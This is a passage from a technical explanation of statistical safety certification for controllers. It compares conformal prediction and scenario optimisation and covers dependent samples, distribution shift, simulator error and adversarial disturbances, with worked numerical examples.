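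The choice of nominal rate also explains why the sets differ in size. With 1,047 samples, the conformal threshold reduced the ellipse's volume by 3.2, from about 19.5, and the scenario threshold reduced it by only 0.2. The conformal ellipse is smaller because it leaves out 5% of future states on average, while the scenario ellipse leaves out less than 1%. With 72,347 samples, the two error rates are close, and both thresholds reduced the volume by 2.6.

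A related problem affects the theorem Dietrich and colleagues use to match the two methods. They look for a sample size N at which both methods have the same β and the same error rate, so that α equals ε. They report that the equations are numerically unstable and turn to large samples instead. At β = 10⁻⁹, the equations have no solution with a finite threshold, because the formula they use for ε makes the expected number of failures about 0.024 at any sample size, which is too few to discard even one sample. The two methods match only if α is smaller than ε.

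Dietrich and colleagues also cite an earlier empirical comparison by Coppola, Peruffo, Lindemann and Mazo (2024) for requirements written in temporal logic, a formal language for the order and timing of events.

Their advice to use the holdout method for a finished set is sound, since it gives the tightest bound and needs no threshold. They also note that split conformal prediction can only move the boundary of a set whose shape is already fixed, whereas a scenario program can choose the shape and certify it with the same samples. The scenario program's bound, however, grows with the number of decision variables or support constraints.

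## What each method assumes about the data

Neither scenario optimisation nor conformal prediction assumes that the data follow a normal distribution or any other particular shape. *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* (2026) points out that the scenario bound holds for any distribution, including one with unbounded disturbances. Avoiding distributional assumptions is therefore not an advantage of conformal prediction over scenario optimisation, although it is often presented as one. Both methods do make assumptions about how the samples relate to one another and to the cases the controller will meet later.

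The assumptions about the data depend on the type of guarantee, not on the method. Average guarantees need only exchangeable samples. This holds for marginal conformal coverage and for the average violation probability of a scenario program, because both proofs use only the fact that the new sample is equally likely to be any of the N + 1. The standard high-confidence guarantees need independent samples from one distribution. In their 2026 comparison, Dietrich and colleagues list this requirement for conformal prediction, scenario optimisation and the holdout method. The zero-failure rule, for example, needs independence because the chance of N safe runs is (1 − q)ᴺ only if the runs are independent.

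For full conformal prediction, which reuses the training data for calibration, even independent data do not guarantee coverage for a particular training set. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* constructs a score that gives zero coverage for a fraction close to α of training sets, although the average coverage over training sets is still 1 − α.

### Exchangeable runs that are not independent

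Suppose an engineer does all the test runs and the fresh run on the same day. The track is dry on half of all days, when the controller never fails, and wet on the other half, when it always fails. The runs are exchangeable, because reordering them does not change their joint distribution, but they are far from independent, because if one fails, all the others do too.

Marginal coverage still holds in this case because the ranking proof needs only exchangeability. With 99 calibration runs and α = 0.01, the fresh score stays within the threshold at least 99% of the time. On wet days, the threshold is in the unsafe range.

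The high-confidence bound fails here because all the runs share the same day's weather, and more runs on that day do not average it out. If the test day is dry, 1,375 runs in a row are safe, and the zero-failure rule certifies a failure rate of at most 1% at β = 10⁻⁶. The failure rate over all days is 50%, so the rule issues a false certificate half the time. The certificate is correct for the rest of that dry day, but that is of little practical use. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* includes an exercise with the same problem, in which every pair of Gaussian observations has the same positive correlation.

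In other cases the bound fails even for the next sample. Suppose a supplier packs sensors in crates of 1,376, exactly one of which is defective. The engineer tests 1,375 and installs the last one. Average coverage holds exactly, since the installed sensor is defective once in 1,376 crates. But whenever all the tested sensors work, the installed one must be defective. The chance of such a misleading test is 1/1,376, about 700 times the promised 10⁻⁶. *Learn then Bet* (2026) states more generally that exchangeability alone does not ensure training-conditional coverage.

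Drawing new weather independently for each run solves the problem of shared weather. In a simulator this takes one line of code, but friction, wind and sensor bias are also random and need to be redrawn too. On a real track it could take 1,375 days, because each run may need a different day.

### Why a trajectory counts as one sample

If each state is labelled by whether the car later crashes, all the states in a rollout get the same label, so the rollout counts as only one independent sample. A five-second rollout at 20 steps per second contains 100 states. An engineer who records 14 safe rollouts and counts every state as a sample would report 1,400 clean samples, enough to certify a crash probability of at most 1% at β = 10⁻⁶. But a controller that crashes in 2% of runs would pass this test 75% of the time. The correct bound from 14 clean runs at the same confidence is 63%.

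States along a trajectory are usually not exchangeable, because their order matters. If clearance falls steadily during a run, the hundredth state always has less clearance than the 99 before it. A threshold calibrated on those 99 states then fails every time, although its nominal conformal coverage is 99%.

Each sample should therefore be a whole rollout. In *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees*, Pantazis and Chong (2026) treat each trajectory as a single random vector and assume that trajectories are independent of each other, but allow any correlation within one. If the system has random disturbances, each rollout needs a newly drawn starting state and disturbance sequence.

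Sometimes the only data are one long recording from a vehicle in service. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) extends training-conditional guarantees to dependent data, but requires a limit on how strong the dependence is. A cruder approach is to cut the recording into segments with gaps between them. If a five-second gap is long enough to make the segments approximately independent, collecting 1,375 five-second segments takes 3.8 hours of driving. The engineer has to justify the choice of five seconds, and no gap removes the dependence caused by conditions that last all day.

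### When deployment differs from the test

Even perfectly independent samples only describe the distribution they came from. Let F be the set of starting states from which the controller fails. The total-variation distance ρ between the test and deployment distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set. F is one such set, so

Pr_deploy(F) ≤ Pr_test(F) + ρ ≤ ε + ρ,

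where the last step holds with confidence 1 − β. The argument works for any certificate of this form, whichever method produced it. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that the same additive term applies to average and to high-confidence conformal guarantees. Without more information the bound can't be improved, because the whole difference ρ could fall on F.

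With ρ = 0.01, a certificate for ε = 0.0001 guarantees only 0.0101 in deployment. If a starting coordinate is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one metre, moving its mean by just 2.5 centimetres gives ρ = 0.01. To keep ρ below 0.0001, the engineer would have to know the mean to within a quarter of a millimetre.

A bound on the density ratio is far more useful for rare failures. If no starting state is more than M times as likely in deployment as in the test, then F is at most M times as likely too, and

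Pr_deploy(F) ≤ M · ε.

To certify ε in deployment, the engineer tests at ε/M. The table compares the two bounds for clean tests at β = 10⁻⁶:

| Clean rollouts | ε in the test | Deployment bound, ρ = 0.01 | Deployment bound, M = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,375 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 13,809 | 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 138,149 | 0.0001 | 0.0101 | 0.0004 |

With the total-variation bound, a hundred times as many rollouts barely halve the result. With the density ratio, they still reduce it a hundredfold.

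The ratio has a weakness too, because M can be infinite. This happens if deployment includes states that the test could never draw. It also happens for two normal distributions with equal spread and slightly different means, because the ratio grows without limit in one tail. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (Heinlein, Alamo and Lucia, 2024) derives a formula for M between normal distributions. Based on this formula, an easy fix would be to test on a wider distribution than the one expected. In the example with the 2.5-centimetre shift, raising the standard deviation of the test distribution from 1 metre to 1.1 gives M = 1.10. If all nine coordinates of a state shift and widen like this independently, M is about 2.4, and certifying 0.0001 takes roughly 330,000 clean rollouts instead of 138,149.

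Heinlein and colleagues also compare measures of shift on a set of 25 normal distributions, with means from −1 to 1 and standard deviations from 1 to 2. They choose the best test distribution for each measure and ask what failure rate the test must establish to guarantee at most 1% for all 25. With the density ratio, the required rate is 0.49%. With three other common measures (total variation, Kullback–Leibler distance and Hellinger distance), no failure probability is permitted.

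They then apply the correction to a scenario program that plans two control inputs from 1,000 sampled disturbances. The samples are uniform over a square, but the real disturbances fall only near its corners, which gives M = 4. The upper bound on the average violation probability is 2/1,001, or about 0.2%, without the shift and about 0.8% with it. Over 800 repetitions, the corrected bound was only slightly above the measured violation rates.

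### A tiny region that most runs reach

The controller can produce a large distribution shift by itself if most runs reach a failing region of tiny volume, as with the faulty strip in the corridor. Suppose an engineer tests a warehouse robot with one-second rollouts from starting points spread uniformly over 100 square metres of floor. The robot crashes within a second only if it starts in a patch of 10 by 10 centimetres beside the charging station. The patch is one ten-thousandth of the floor, so a large test correctly certifies a failure rate just above 0.0001.

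But the controller sends the robot to the charging station at the end of each job. Suppose that 30 seconds into the job, 90% of runs are in the patch and all of them crash. The patch then has a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.0001 in the test, so the density ratio is at least 9,000 and the total-variation distance is at least 0.8999. Both formulas therefore allow the true failure rate of 0.9, but nobody who sampled the floor uniformly would have guessed a density-ratio bound of M = 9,000.

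Sampling whole jobs would reveal the problem here too. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) takes this approach with learned safety filters, which override another controller when the system is near danger. It draws starting states from the deployment distribution, runs the finished combination of controllers from each, and records one safety margin per trajectory. Any later change to the controller alters the trajectories and so requires a new test.

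### Correcting for a shift

Weighted conformal prediction corrects for a shift whose density ratio is known at every state. Each calibration run gets the weight

w(x) = p_deploy(x) / p_test(x),

where x is its starting state. The fresh run also gets its weight, with a score of infinity because its real score is unknown. The threshold is then the smallest score that has at least 1 − α of the total weight at or below it. This restores marginal coverage.

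Weighting requires more samples when the weights are more unequal. If deployment uses only half the range of each of nine coordinates, on average 511 out of 512 uniform test samples get a weight of zero. At α = 0.01, at least 99 samples must have nonzero weight, which takes about 50,700 runs. An engineer who knows both densities and has a simulator can instead draw 99 starting states from the deployment distribution. Weighting makes sense for recorded data that cannot be collected again. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) reports that density ratios are hard to evaluate, particularly in high dimensions, and that this has limited the practical use of weighting.

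*Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) studies weights that need no density ratio, such as larger weights for recent data. If the effective sample size is large, mild violations of exchangeability cause only mild errors in coverage. Coverage will be too low if the data are becoming more variable and too high if they are becoming less variable. The method doesn't measure how large the violation is.

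Robust conformal prediction assumes only a limit ρ on the size of the shift and widens the threshold to cover the worst case within that limit. If the shift is measured in total variation, running the ordinary method at α − ρ is enough. With α = 0.01 and ρ = 0.005, the minimum calibration set grows from 99 runs to 199. For a high-confidence bound of 1% at β = 10⁻⁶, the number of clean runs needed doubles to 2,757. If ρ is as large as α, no finite threshold works.

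The limit can also apply to how far each score moves. If every score in deployment has a counterpart in the test that differs by at most r, adding r to the threshold preserves coverage without any more samples. For a clearance score with r = 0.05 metres, the robot keeps an extra five centimetres away from everything. This version can handle situations that the test never contained, as long as they don't worsen the scores by more than r.

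Adaptive methods give up on describing the shift and react to errors as they happen. In a rule that Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, the nominal error rate changes after each prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − eₜ),

where eₜ is 1 if the prediction region missed and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the speed of adjustment. A miss lowers αₜ and widens the next region. If αₜ falls below zero, the region becomes infinite and can't miss, so αₜ rises again. It therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up the changes over T steps shows that the observed error rate differs from α by at most (1 + γ)/(γT), whatever the data do. With γ = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, that is about one percentage point.

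This guarantee needs no assumption about the distribution, but it covers only the long-run average. A method that misses one time in a hundred could still miss every time a pedestrian steps into the road. The rule also learns only from misses, so it suits forecasts, where a miss may be harmless, much better than it suits crashes. It can produce an infinite region, which is of little help to a robot that has to keep moving.

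Scenario optimisation also has robust versions. Pantazis and Chong surround each sampled trajectory with all the trajectories within a distance R and look for a set that contains them. To keep outliers from inflating the set, they allow some trajectories to lie partly outside it, with a penalty. The number of trajectories that touch or leave the set after the worst perturbation determines the bound on the violation probability. The method requires a convex program with a unique solution.

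They also cover deployment distributions within a Wasserstein distance W of the test distribution. This distance is the least average distance trajectories must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. A deployed trajectory can leave the set only if its test counterpart was already a violation under perturbations of size R, or if the two are more than R apart. By Markov's inequality, the second event has probability at most W/R, so the bound gains a term of W/R. With R = 0.1 metres and W = 0.001 metres, this term is 0.01, again a hundred times larger than an ε of 0.0001. Raising R reduces the term without more samples but enlarges the set.

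### A learned predictor in ten shifted environments

In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) test robust conformal prediction on a simulated vehicle that shares a two-lane corridor with two other moving agents. A learned predictor forecasts the agents' paths, and a planner keeps the vehicle outside a conformal region around each forecast. The target is a 90% probability that all the regions in a run contain the agents' actual paths.

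In the original calibration data, the two agents keep to their own lanes. In the ten test environments, they move slightly faster and head for the centre line, crossing it in eight. The agents' destinations in the two data sets don't overlap, so the total-variation distance between them is 1, the density ratio is infinite, and neither correction could give a useful result for a shift in destinations.

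Rahaman and colleagues instead measure the shift in the prediction errors. They train a generative model on five of the environments to produce synthetic errors for a given sideways speed of the agents. During a run, the software measures that speed, uses the model to generate calibration errors for it, and adds a margin for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

When the planner fixed its whole route at the start, the standard method with its old calibration data led to frequent safety violations, and synthetic data without the extra margin also led to violations. Synthetic data with the margin met the 90% coverage target in all ten environments, including the five that the generative model had not seen, and safety was close to perfect. Replanning at every step reduced collisions for the weaker methods too, even where their coverage was poor, so feedback can make a failed coverage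 guarantee hard to notice, at least for a while.

The margin is only as good as the estimate of the shift, which requires data from the new environment or similar ones. Planning also takes longer. With 500 to 1,000 synthetic samples, each planning step took up to half a second, compared with 42 milliseconds for planning alone. Rahaman and colleagues consider this fast enough for real-time use, but the simulated vehicle moves in steps of an eighth of a second. They leave to future work the case in which other agents react to the vehicle, so that a new plan changes the distribution it was calibrated for.

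### Errors in the simulator

More rollouts in a faulty simulator give a more precise estimate of the wrong failure rate. The simplest correction applies if the engineer can bound the difference between a simulated run and the real run from the same start. Suppose each of the three cars is always within 5 centimetres of its simulated position. The simulated distance between two cars is then wrong by at most 10 centimetres, so the engineer counts every simulated run with a clearance of 10 centimetres or less as a failure. This requires no extra rollouts, but more of them will count as failures.

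An absolute limit on the simulator's error is rarely available, but the engineer can estimate one by pairing real and simulated runs. If 1,375 pairs all agree to within 5 centimetres, then at β = 10⁻⁶ at most 1% of runs differ by more. The real failure rate is then at most the simulated bound plus 1%. But the same 1,375 real runs, if none of them failed, would have certified a failure rate of at most 1% without a simulator. Paired runs are more useful if the error limit carries over to other controllers. This needs a separate argument, because a new controller visits different states and may exploit different faults in the model.

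### Disturbances chosen by an opponent

Random sampling also gives little information about disturbances that someone chooses in order to cause harm. Suppose that a gust pushes a drone left or right at each of 20 steps, and that from a given start only one of the 2²⁰ possible sequences makes it crash. With random gusts, the failure rate is about one in a million. A test of 138,149 runs will probably show no crashes, and its bound of 0.0001 on the failure rate is correct, but an opponent who controls the gusts can crash the drone every time.

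The density ratio between the opponent's choice and random gusts is 2²⁰, or about a million. Random sampling would need about 14.5 million runs from that one start to rule out a single bad sequence at β = 10⁻⁶. Trying every sequence once takes just over a million runs and gives a certain answer. Neither method is practical with more steps or continuous disturbances.

Pantazis and Chong's perturbations don't solve this problem by themselves, because they limit how far the opponent can move the recorded trajectory, and a small push can have a large effect by the end of a run. Training an opponent, such as the pursuer in Bansal and Tomlin's chase, gives a harder test than random gusts, but rollouts without a failure certify safety only against that pursuer, and a stronger one may exist.

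The engineer can still draw the starting states at random if a separate calculation handles the disturbance. For each start, a solver or a guaranteed outer bound on the trajectories must prove that no permitted disturbance causes a crash. Any start without such a proof counts as a failure. The binomial formula then bounds the share of starts from which an opponent could cause a crash. If all 1,375 sampled starts have proofs, that bound is 1% at β = 10⁻⁶. For a neural controller in nine dimensions, each proof may be much harder to compute than a rollout.
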